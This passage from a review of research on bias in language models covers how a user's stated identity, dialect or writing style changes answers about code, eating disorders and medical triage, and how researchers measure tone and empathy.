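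Fang and colleagues also rewrote a second test as requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. Claude 3.7 recommended the reactions that experts preferred less often to women and non-binary users than to men, while a version of Qwen3 4B recommended them more often to women and non-binary users. The direction of a gap in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another.

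The researchers then tried to remove the effect by training two small models on 500 examples that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the profile. In Gemma-2-2B, a gap of 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users became one of 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged users. The model's score on a test of following instructions also fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

### Mentioning the user and getting the code right

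*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, the study in which a model often greeted programmers or referred to their experience, also tested whether the code worked. The researchers gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts described the developer in 18 ways, combining nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (one or seven years). A neutral prompt gave no description. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

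How often a model mentioned the user was a poor indicator of whether its answers were correct. Gemini's answers to non-binary developers contained about half as many references to identity as its answers to men and women, but its only significant drop in accuracy was for a non-binary developer. The rates of these references are also high by design, because the researchers tried five prompt formats and chose the one that produced the most.

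Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt. Its accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points lower on average with a description, and 3.6 points lower with the description of an inexperienced Indian non-binary developer. Gemini solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with that description, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for 18 comparisons. Scores were also lower with the other 17 descriptions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers ran each prompt once and compared all 18 descriptions with the same neutral run. If that run scored high by chance, every description would look worse.

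Comparing developers with each other avoids that problem and addresses fairness more directly. Averaged over nationality and experience, Gemini's accuracy was about 0.1 points lower for women than for men. It was about 1 point lower for junior developers than for senior ones.

GPT-OSS seemed to do the opposite. It solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 41.2% on average with a description, and all 18 improvements were statistically significant. But this model often reached its output limit while still reasoning and never produced a program. It lost 275 answers this way with the neutral prompt and about 203 with each description, all of which the study counted as failures. Excluding them raises the two figures to 49.6% and 51.0% and shrinks the advantage from 4.5 points to 1.4. The 1.4-point figure probably understates the effect, since most of the lost answers were to hard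 problems and more of them were lost with the neutral prompt. Still, much of the apparent gain came from finishing more often rather than writing better programs.

The researchers also computed a maintainability index, which uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easy it will be to change. Gemini's programs averaged 75.6 with the neutral prompt and scored lower with all 18 descriptions, down to 65.8 for a junior Spanish woman. In the abstract, the researchers call these differences negligible, but in the detailed results they class two as large and seven as medium.

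The losses in maintainability were greater for junior developers. Their lower index could reflect longer code that spells out each step, which a beginner may want. Part of the loss could also be an artefact, since the researchers warn that added text in the user's own language may distort the index. GPT-OSS showed no significant difference in maintainability for any developer.

### Eating disorders and a safety rubric

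The safety of health advice, unlike the correctness of a program, depends on who is asking. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. Many were about how to lose weight quickly and hinted at an illness without stating one. The researchers sent 97 questions to three open-weight models from 2026: Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B. They sent each question once on its own and 16 times with a short profile of the user. Each profile stated two of the following: race, gender, and current and goal body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

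The rubric covers seven kinds of harm, including encouraging disordered behaviour, helping to conceal symptoms and spreading narrow ideas of who gets an eating disorder. For each kind, an answer earns 2 points if the risk is low, 1 if it is medium and 0 if it is high:

safety score = total points ÷ 14

An answer with five low ratings, one medium and one high earns 11 of 14 points, or 79%. The score leaves out refusals, but this has little effect because the models refused only 0.04% of the time.

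Adding a profile raised the average score by 6 to 8 points, and high-risk ratings were about twice as common without one. About 70% of the profiles stated or hinted at an eating disorder, for example by mentioning a relapse, and these raised the score by 10 to 14 points. The models often failed to recognise the danger from the question alone, even when its wording would have alerted someone familiar with the illness.

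The score also varied with the user's BMI, gender and race. All three models gave safer answers to users with a low BMI than to those with a high BMI, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Moving two of the seven ratings from low to medium risk changes the score by roughly 15 points. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 points. Wang, Chu and colleagues see the pattern as consistent with a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women.

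Some of the BMI gap may be justified, which is much harder to argue for a gap by race. Someone who is already underweight and wants to lose more weight faces a more immediate physical danger, and a low goal BMI is a warning sign. Under the labels that Demir and colleagues use for prompt pairs, BMI would belong at least partly under "dependent". But people with a high BMI also develop eating disorders, and a user who discloses one needs protection at any weight.

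The smaller gaps also depend on scores from Claude, which saw the full message, including the user's race, gender and BMI. The rubric included whether an answer suited the user's vulnerability, so if Claude associated eating disorders with White women, its scores could differ between groups even for identical answers.

One annotator with clinical expertise checked a sample of the ratings and gave the same rating as Claude in 74% of cases. Claude rated the risk too low in 18% of cases and too high in 7%. The check covered only answers to questions without a profile, so it can't show whether Claude rated answers to different groups by the same standard. Uneven rating is less likely to explain the 15- to 25-point gaps than the gaps of a few points.

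### Is the patient the one asking?

Most of the large medical tests describe a patient to the model and ask what care to give. The most likely user is then a clinician, so these tests measure third-person fairness, or how the model treats the person described rather than the user. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

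*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises findings that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

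These results show that a stated background can change medical recommendations, but they don't show which groups get better care, since unneeded invasive procedures and missed scans are both harms. Testing accuracy would require doctors to first decide the right level of care for each case.

Newer models haven't clearly improved. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5's recommendations varied with the patient's background at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and on several measures GPT-5 seemed worse. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found similar problems in three Chinese models, also using clinical tasks that described the patient. Qwen, for example, estimated a lower need for pain medication in women.

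ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a consumer tool that patients use themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each tested under 16 conditions, to check whether the tool recommended the right level of urgency. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but with only 960 answers, the test couldn't rule out differences large enough to matter to a patient.

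The tool's low overall accuracy was a bigger problem than any gap between patient groups that the test could detect. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and told patients with conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its recommendation often became less urgent when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

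### How many users have a biography?

Stated biographies give a clearer comparison than real conversation histories, but few people describe their schooling, hobbies and home village before asking a science question. A chatbot with a memory can still build up a similar profile because the system itself chooses details to store, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes for ChatGPT. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite work by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that found lower performance both when real ChatGPT users entered test questions themselves and when researchers simulated those users' profiles. This supports the idea that stored information can affect accuracy, but it doesn't show how large any gap between groups is.

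But a stored memory rarely looks like Alexei's biography. It may be a short note in the system prompt, written in standard English, that the user lives in Russia and repairs cars. Such a note would remove the broken English and make the model less likely to play the character, so the gap might be smaller. To learn what users of a particular chatbot experience, testers should present facts about the user in the same form that chatbot stores them.

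Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy with a wealthy user's profile as well as a poor user's, so a prompt with no profile isn't enough of a baseline. A profile of neutral facts, such as a favourite sport, would show how much of a change comes from having any profile at all.

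## Do dialect and writing style change the answer?

Unlike a name, a dialect changes the wording of the request itself. Rewriting a question in AAVE, which some researchers call African American English or African American Language, alters its grammar and spelling, and can also change its length, formality and even meaning. This may be one reason why Tonneau and colleagues found that results for dialect agreed less with results for the other cues than those results agreed with one another.

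If the answer changes too, the model may have learned stereotypes about people who use the dialect, misinterpreted the question, or only matched its reply to a more casual style. Each cause would need a different remedy, so a good test tries to tell the causes apart.

### Making two versions of the same request

Text that people wrote in their own dialect for their own purposes is the most natural test material, but it usually has no counterpart in the standard language. A tester who compares letters from Jamaica with Reddit posts from American cities is also comparing different subjects and kinds of writing. One solution is to have people translate dialect text into the standard language. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used 2,019 tweets in AAVE with standard English translations. For example, "cus they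 be feelin too real" became "because they feel too real".

Matching texts for meaning hides differences in what people write about, so Hofmann and colleagues also ran their experiments on unrelated tweets, 2,000 in each dialect. The results were broadly the same with matched and unmatched texts.

Rules can automatically convert any standard English text into dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) applied ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation. Three AAVE speakers had earlier checked the grammar rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time. AAVE-speaking linguistics students rated posts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

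A language model can also translate standard text into dialect. It handles whole sentences better than rules do, but it may exaggerate the dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, avoided this by starting with 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects and having GPT-4o translate them into standard German. A native German speaker corrected every translation. This kept the dialect text authentic, although the checker probably didn't speak all seven dialects.

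Even a perfect translation into dialect is unusual for a model trained mostly on standard text. Researchers therefore add a control by randomly damaging the standard version. Bui and colleagues altered each word with 50% probability, by changing a letter or by deleting, replacing or inserting a word. If the damaged text has the same effect as the dialect, the model is reacting to unusual text in general.

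### What models assume about dialect speakers

Hofmann and colleagues adapted a technique from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a model a tweet without mentioning race, asked what a person who says this tends to be, and measured the probability it assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They compared the probabilities for tweets in African American Vernacular English and in standard English.

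The 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are all long out of date. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAVE were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White American students had chosen the same words for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated most strongly with AAVE text were all negative.

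The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched AAVE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a single text from the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAVE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. The effects of randomly damaged text and of other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could not account for the stereotypes.

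Bui and colleagues found similar prejudices in ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. They showed each model two writers, one using standard German and one using a dialect, and asked it to assign ten adjectives between them. For education, the score is:

bias = (uneducated adjectives ÷ all adjectives given to the dialect writer) + (educated adjectives ÷ all adjectives given to the standard writer) − 1

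If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the bias score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Random assignment scores 0 on average. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, giving practically every "uneducated" word to the dialect writer. In choices such as which writer to send to a stall hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers, it followed the stereotype about 95% of the time.

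These scores show how consistently a model prefers one writer, not how large the difference is. The test makes the model choose between two writers side by side, so even a slight preference can produce a score near 1. In an ordinary chat, there is no second writer to compare with the user. The damaged-text control still supports the finding, because dialect produced a stronger bias than random errors for almost every trait.

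Naming the dialect usually had a greater effect than using it. This was true for 88% of the significant differences between the two conditions in the job and housing decisions. The result seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models gave positive adjectives when race was mentioned. The explanation may be that developers have worked hard to stop models from making insulting remarks about race but, as Bui and colleagues suspect, have largely overlooked dialect.

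Both teams also found stronger dialect bias in larger models. When models made decisions based on German dialect text, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. A more capable model may therefore understand a dialect better and still stereotype its speakers more.

### Answers to ten varieties of English

All of this concerns third-person fairness, because the models were judging the writers rather than replying to them. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how a chatbot treats the writers as users. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, AAVE, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean.

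The researchers counted ten typical features of each variety of English in the messages and in the replies. The replies contained 78% as many American features as the messages did, 72% as many British features, 16% as many Indian features, and 2% as many Jamaican features. Many people who used British spelling got replies in American spelling.

Native speakers then rated the replies to messages in their own variety on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated 9% worse on comprehension of the message, 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning. Replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English were particularly condescending. Yet replies to the eight varieties were also rated 10% more respectful, perhaps because the speakers associated standard English with respect.

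Asking the model to write like the user didn't solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 was told to match the style of a message, comprehension fell by 6% and stereotyping rose by 9%. With the same instruction, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on comprehension and warmth, but stereotyping was 18% higher. One Singaporean complained of "super exaggerated Singlish", and an AAVE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot writing in AAVE. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 without the instruction, so the ratings don't cover its default replies.

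This study's great strength is that it used authentic messages and native speakers, but the messages didn't match in content. Most of the Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian ones came from personal letters, the American and British ones from Reddit, and the Singaporean ones from text messages. A chatbot may well sound more patronising answering a stranger's family letter than answering a post about a city. Some groups of raters may also have marked more strictly than others. The 15% is therefore reasonable evidence that speakers of these varieties felt talked down to, but dialect may not explain all of it.

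### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) seems to point the other way. Haq and Saldías had two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts described the user as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no profile but gave the instruction in AAVE or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. A control used standard English without a profile.

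The researchers used BERTScore to measure how close each answer came to the original Wikipedia text. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The table shows the average differences.

| Comparison | Black user or AAVE | Singaporean user or Singlish |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity, compared with a user who stated he was White | −0.008 | −0.010 |
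| Dialect, compared with standard English and no profile | −0.003 | +0.007 |

Answers to instructions in AAVE were closer to Wikipedia than answers to a user who said he was Black, but slightly further from it than answers to instructions in standard English. Only instructions in Singlish got answers closer to Wikipedia than standard English did. Averaged over all groups, leaving out the stated identity raised the score by about 0.015. That average includes the standard English control, so part of the gain must come from leaving out the identity rather than from adding a dialect.

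All these differences are tiny, and a lower score doesn't always mean a worse answer. In one example, the answer for the Black user gave much the same information as the others but ended by wishing him luck with his sales work. A remark like that makes the answer less similar to an encyclopedia but no less accurate. Other answers differed more. Those about a former US congressman were vaguer when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, while the answers to dialect prompts mentioned his conviction and prison term. One of the two models also refused less often when the instruction was in dialect than when the user stated an identity, although most of the replies counted as refusals were requests for clarification.

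This result is compatible with the poor ratings that Fleisig and colleagues collected, because the two studies tested different things. Haq and Saldías wrote only the instruction in dialect and kept the sentence to complete in standard English, so a model could do well while understanding little dialect. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, the whole message was in the user's variety, and the reply had to make sense to speakers of that variety. Haq and Saldías also measured the answers' similarity to Wikipedia, which can't detect condescension, and didn't have native speakers rate them.

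A chatbot can serve AAVE writers better than users who say they are Black, yet still serve both groups worse than users who write standard English and say nothing about themselves. Other recent evidence, including Zhou and colleagues' results for less fluent prompts, suggests that chatbots serve users worse when their writing is unusual.

The dialect instructions were also rather artificial. Haq and Saldías drafted them with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but didn't have native speakers write them. The AAVE instruction, as printed, contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me". Each dialect had only one instruction, which preceded every sentence, so a peculiarity in its wording could affect the whole result.

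### Phrasing associated with women and men

Writing style can signal a user's group even without dialect. Linguists have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether such phrasing affects the help people get with work-related writing. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two versions, one in a style associated with women and one in a style associated with men. They then sent the pairs to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral and a small Llama model, none of them recent.

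The women-associated requests generally got plainer answers with shorter words. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4, the emails had a US reading grade level of about 9.6 for the women-associated phrasing and 9.9 for the men-associated phrasing, and the job applications 13.3 and 13.7. Answers to the women-associated phrasing were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 for emails and 66.0 against 67.7 for job applications on a measure based on parts of speech. The length of the answers didn't differ significantly in the repeat, although the abstract describes those to women-associated requests as shorter.

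Van Koevering and Field tested whether the effect arose because the model copied the style of the request. The formality of the prompt explained at most 8% of the variation in the formality of the answer. Prompt complexity explained up to 34% of the variation in answer complexity, depending on the measure and the type of document. They also checked whether the model had carried hedges and similar features into its answers, which might have made the language simpler. Those features accounted for only part of the effect, and only on a few measures.

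These checks make it unlikely that the model fully copies the prompt's style, but they don't rule out partial copying. The two kinds of prompt differed by 15 points on the formality measure and the emails by about 3, so a model that copied a fifth of the difference between prompts would produce the whole gap between emails. Even then, prompt formality could explain little of the total variation, because emails differ in many other ways. Politeness is better evidence against mirroring, because the women-associated prompts contained 7 to 60 times as many polite expressions, yet the answers were no more polite.

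A model may also be responding to the literal meaning of "we". When a user wrote "Let's compose an email together", the model offered to help before giving a draft. When the user wrote "Compose an email", it went straight to the email. If the scores included such introductions, some of the lost formality came from the friendly conversation around the document rather than the document itself.

To compare phrasing with names, the researchers added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each prompt. The names did not significantly change the complexity of the answers, while the effects of phrasing remained. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the small Llama model. These identified the phrasing style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both were most accurate at the same stage of processing, which the researchers interpret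 in the abstract as a sign of a shared mechanism. However, in the detailed analysis they describe the two signals as largely independent, so there is little reason to think that the model used phrasing to guess the user's gender.

Real users would probably see smaller differences. People rated the realism of actual requests at 4.37 out of 5 and the men-associated rewrites at 4.33, but the women-associated rewrites at only 3.35. One women-associated rewrite added "right?", "isn't it?", "sort of" and "perhaps" to a short request about a homework grade, though fewer than 1% of sentences in real chats contained a tag question. The rewriting also sometimes changed the task slightly, but in 57 of 60 pairs, most raters judged that the task stayed the same.

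Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, and many employers would welcome an email that is easier to read. GPT-4 was asked which author seemed more competent in each of 105 pairs of documents, nearly three-quarters of them job applications. It chose the version associated with men 25 times and the version associated with women 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie. This hints at a disadvantage for people who write in the style associated with women, but human readers would have to confirm it.

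### Typing errors and anxious patients

In medicine, small changes in writing style can affect more than tone. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't change the treatment. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Simple programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and a language model made some messages more uncertain or more colourful. The uncertain style was meant to represent patients with health anxiety, and the typing errors were meant to represent patients with little technical skill or limited English.

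GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to come in for a visit, or to use a clinical resource such as a test. The table shows how often the models gave each kind of advice compared with the unaltered messages, as an average change in percentage points.

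| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Less care: managing at home | Less care: visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Advice often changed, sometimes towards more care but more often towards less. Some of these changes were errors when judged against the doctors' answers that Gourabathina and colleagues used for comparison. On the question of managing at home, for example, colourful language added 5.9 points to the rate of errors that reduced care.

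Extra spaces are the clearest case because they carry no meaning. After the researchers inserted them, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Removing extra spaces before a message reaches the model would be an easy precaution.

The effects of colourful and uncertain language are harder to interpret, because the colourful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a doctor may have good reason to ask more questions when a patient sounds unsure about a symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models respond to changes in gender, style and format. If clinicians change their advice in the same way as the model, the model's shift is less clearly a fault.

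The altered messages only imitate how real patients write. Someone with limited English makes different mistakes from a program that swaps letters at random. Gourabathina told MIT News that models are often trained on medical exam questions and then used for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Exam questions are also tidily written, which may be one reason untidy messages cause trouble.

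### Do reward models penalise dialect?

If the reward models used in training score dialect less reliably, a chatbot gets poorer guidance on how to answer people who write in it. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and counted a model as correct if it scored the better answer higher. When they used their rules to convert the requests and answers to AAVE, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

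All 17 reward models also scored answers converted to AAVE lower than the standard English originals. But the converted text was only moderately natural, so the models may have been penalising awkward writing. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the standard English version significantly higher, nine scored the AAVE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues point out that these texts were mostly tweets without a request to answer, and that scoring such texts is an unusual task for a reward model. Neither test alone can settle whether reward models are biased against AAVE as people write it.

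Even when a request was in converted AAVE, every reward model scored standard English answers higher. GPT-3.5 likewise replies to almost everyone in standard American English. Some users may want standard English replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAVE speakers found a chatbot that used AAVE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A loss of accuracy in picking the better of two answers is a clearer fault than a standard English reply, because users who write in AAVE still need the better answer.

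Hofmann and colleagues found the stereotypes in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which had no training on human feedback, so reward models can't be the original source. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5 more positive than GPT-3 about African Americans when asked directly, but had no clear effect on its associations with AAVE. The models probably learned those associations from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect and few authentic examples. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAVE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, which could also explain why models misunderstand it. Reward models may fail to correct these problems or make them worse, but Mire and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with their scores, so they couldn't measure how much the loss of accuracy affects a chatbot's users.

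## How is tone measured, and does it differ between users?

The native speakers who found GPT-3.5 condescending were judging its tone, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers measure tone by counting words, applying formulas, or asking a model or a person for a rating. Each method covers only part of what people mean by tone, and two methods can give different results for the same pair of answers.

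### Counting words and syllables

A sentiment score adds up the positive and negative associations of the words in a text. VADER, a common program for this, uses a word list and a few rules to give each text a score from −1 to +1. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit for fairness tests that uses VADER by default to compare matched answers. The method is easy to run and repeat, but its scores depend on subject matter as well as tone. Advice that mentions debt or illness tends to score lower than advice that doesn't, even if it is kindly worded.

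Counts of politeness words ("please", "thank you") and hedges ("might", "perhaps") are just as easy to produce but harder to interpret. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) explains that hedging is itself a way of being polite, because it avoids imposing on the listener. "You might want to call a lawyer" can express courtesy or doubt, and users should want to hear doubt when it is warranted.

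Word counts also miss politeness that depends on the situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Persian *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals in which the right reply is often the opposite of the direct one. According to the survey, models reproduce the surface markers of politeness, which word counts measure, but do not reliably apply the norms across cultures.

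Even a single word's tone can be ambiguous. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, ran an earlier version of the librarian test on six models, with about 2,500 replies from most of them. Llama 3.1 8B used "dear" in 66.2% of its replies to women and 48.4% of those to men. With samples that large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper describes "dear" as a formal opening in one passage and a warm one in another, so it isn't clear whether the replies to women were more formal or warmer.

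The other five models showed no significant difference by sex. The method could detect differences in style when they were large. Simple classifiers correctly identified the writer's role, such as professor or undergraduate, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies 50% to 54% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. However, the emails stated the writer's role outright and only hinted at sex and race through a name.

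Reading-level formulas can detect simpler language, such as the slightly plainer emails GPT-4 wrote in response to phrasing associated with women, but they can't detect whether the simpler text has lost information. Measuring length has a similar limitation, because extra words may be useful detail or padding.

Two invented answers to someone who wants a pay rise show how these measures can disagree:

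- **Answer A:** "Ask for eight percent more. List three results that earned the company money. If your manager refuses, ask which target to reach next."
- **Answer B:** "What a great question! Perhaps you could ask your boss nicely for a little more money. Please feel proud of yourself for trying!"

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words minus negative words | −1 | +3 |
| Politeness words | 0 | 1 |
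| Hedges | 0 | 2 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Length in words | 23 | 23 |
| Usable advice (a figure, evidence, a plan for refusal) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The sentiment score here counts "refuses" as negative and "great", "nicely" and "proud" as positive. B scores better on sentiment and politeness but rates as less confident because it hedges more. The two answers are equal in length. None of the word counts shows that B talks to an adult as if to a child.

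### Asking a model or a person

A model judge can check for condescension directly if its rubric includes it. If the rubric covers only warmth, the judge would probably favour answer B.

Some questions also get more consistent answers than others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, crowd workers and three models rate 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at 0.60, and the crowd workers agreed with them less.

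Experts agreed most on features a reader can point to in the text. Their agreement was 0.76 on whether the reply explored the other person's feelings, for instance by asking about them, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings. Both questions come from EPITOME, a widely used empathy scale, and Kumar and colleagues found low expert agreement on two of its three parts. Their experiment didn't vary the identity of the person seeking support, so it can't show whether a model judge applies the same standard to every group.

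Ratings by the people concerned come closest to measuring what matters, but different groups may use the same scale differently. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-White participants rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's empathy at 3.81 on average, and White participants rated it at 3.53. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but non-White participants also rated the other models higher than White participants did. If each group rates only the answers written for its own members, a tester can't tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the answers or the raters. The tester can separate the two by having both groups rate both sets of answers.

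### Thirty requests for career advice

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tone varies between users even when it helps all of them. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and opened each with a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Two options each for age, gender and nationality gave eight identities. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered every version once, in a fixed format of roughly 120 to 150 words.

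Neither model refused anyone. The researchers compared the answers by VADER sentiment score and by counts of politeness words, hedges and discouraging words. The table lists the largest differences in hedging for GPT-4 and in sentiment for Llama. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if identity had no effect.

| Measure | Lower average | Higher average | Gap | Probability |
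|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women, 0.40 | Younger US-born men, 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women, 0.40 | Younger immigrant men, 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant women, 0.55 | Younger immigrant men, 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant women, 0.55 | Younger US-born men, 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.070 |

Politeness ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 for GPT-4 and from 0.17 to 0.43 for Llama, with no pattern common to both models. The largest gaps in GPT-4's sentiment scores and in Llama's hedging were not significant.

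The hedging gap is large in relative terms but comes from few words. The study describes its hedging figures as rates per 100 words, yet every figure is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests they are average counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 answers to older US-born women and 22 or 23 in its 30 answers to younger men, a difference of about one hedge for every three answers.

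The sample is too small to support a claim about any of these groups. Eight identities make 28 pairs, which gives 224 comparisons across four measures and two models. If identity had no effect, about 11 of those comparisons would be expected to have a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for just the 28 pairs on one measure lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and the lowest probability in the table is 0.012. The test also collected only one answer per request, so it can't measure how much the wording would vary if the same request were repeated.

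Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons and describe their results as exploratory, although they call the differences "systematic" in their abstract. The finding of equal access is firmer, but a small difference in refusals could have gone undetected. A model that refused 5% of requests from one group would still answer all of 30 requests about one time in five.

### Empathy towards people in distress

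Tone matters more to someone seeking emotional support than to someone polishing a CV. An early test, by Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, used posts from mental-health forums on Reddit. GPT-4 guessed each writer's race from the post, and classifiers based on EPITOME scored the replies that GPT-4 and other models wrote. Depending on the prompt and the part of the scale, GPT-4's replies scored 2% to 15% lower for writers it took to be Black, and 5% to 17% lower for those it took to be Asian, than for White writers or those whose race it couldn't guess. (The abstract puts the upper figure for Black writers at 13%.)

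The posts came from different people with different troubles, so their content may explain the gap. The groups were also uneven, with 253 posts by apparently Black writers, 58 by apparently Asian writers and 47 by apparently White writers. Replies from Reddit users showed a similar pattern, averaging 0.447 for apparently Black writers and 0.503 for apparently White ones. People and GPT-4 could have had the same bias, or both could have been reacting to what the posts were about.

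Gabriel and colleagues also ran a matched test. They took 11 posts with no sign of the writer's identity and added details suggesting or stating that the writer was a Black or White man or woman. GPT-4's average empathy score across these versions was 0.50 for Black writers and 0.51 for White ones. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result gives little support to the large gaps in the unmatched test. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2023 version of GPT-4.

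Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four newer models 300 descriptions of emotional experiences, with 315 combinations of age, gender and culture. Traits that affected replies on their own often had less effect when combined with others. When the profile said only that the user was over 55, Llama 3 70B's score for exploring feelings fell by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the drop was 0.003 when the profile also included other traits. Testing one trait at a time may therefore exaggerate how much that trait affects replies to a real person. The researchers also asked the models to tailor their replies to the profile, which few users would do.

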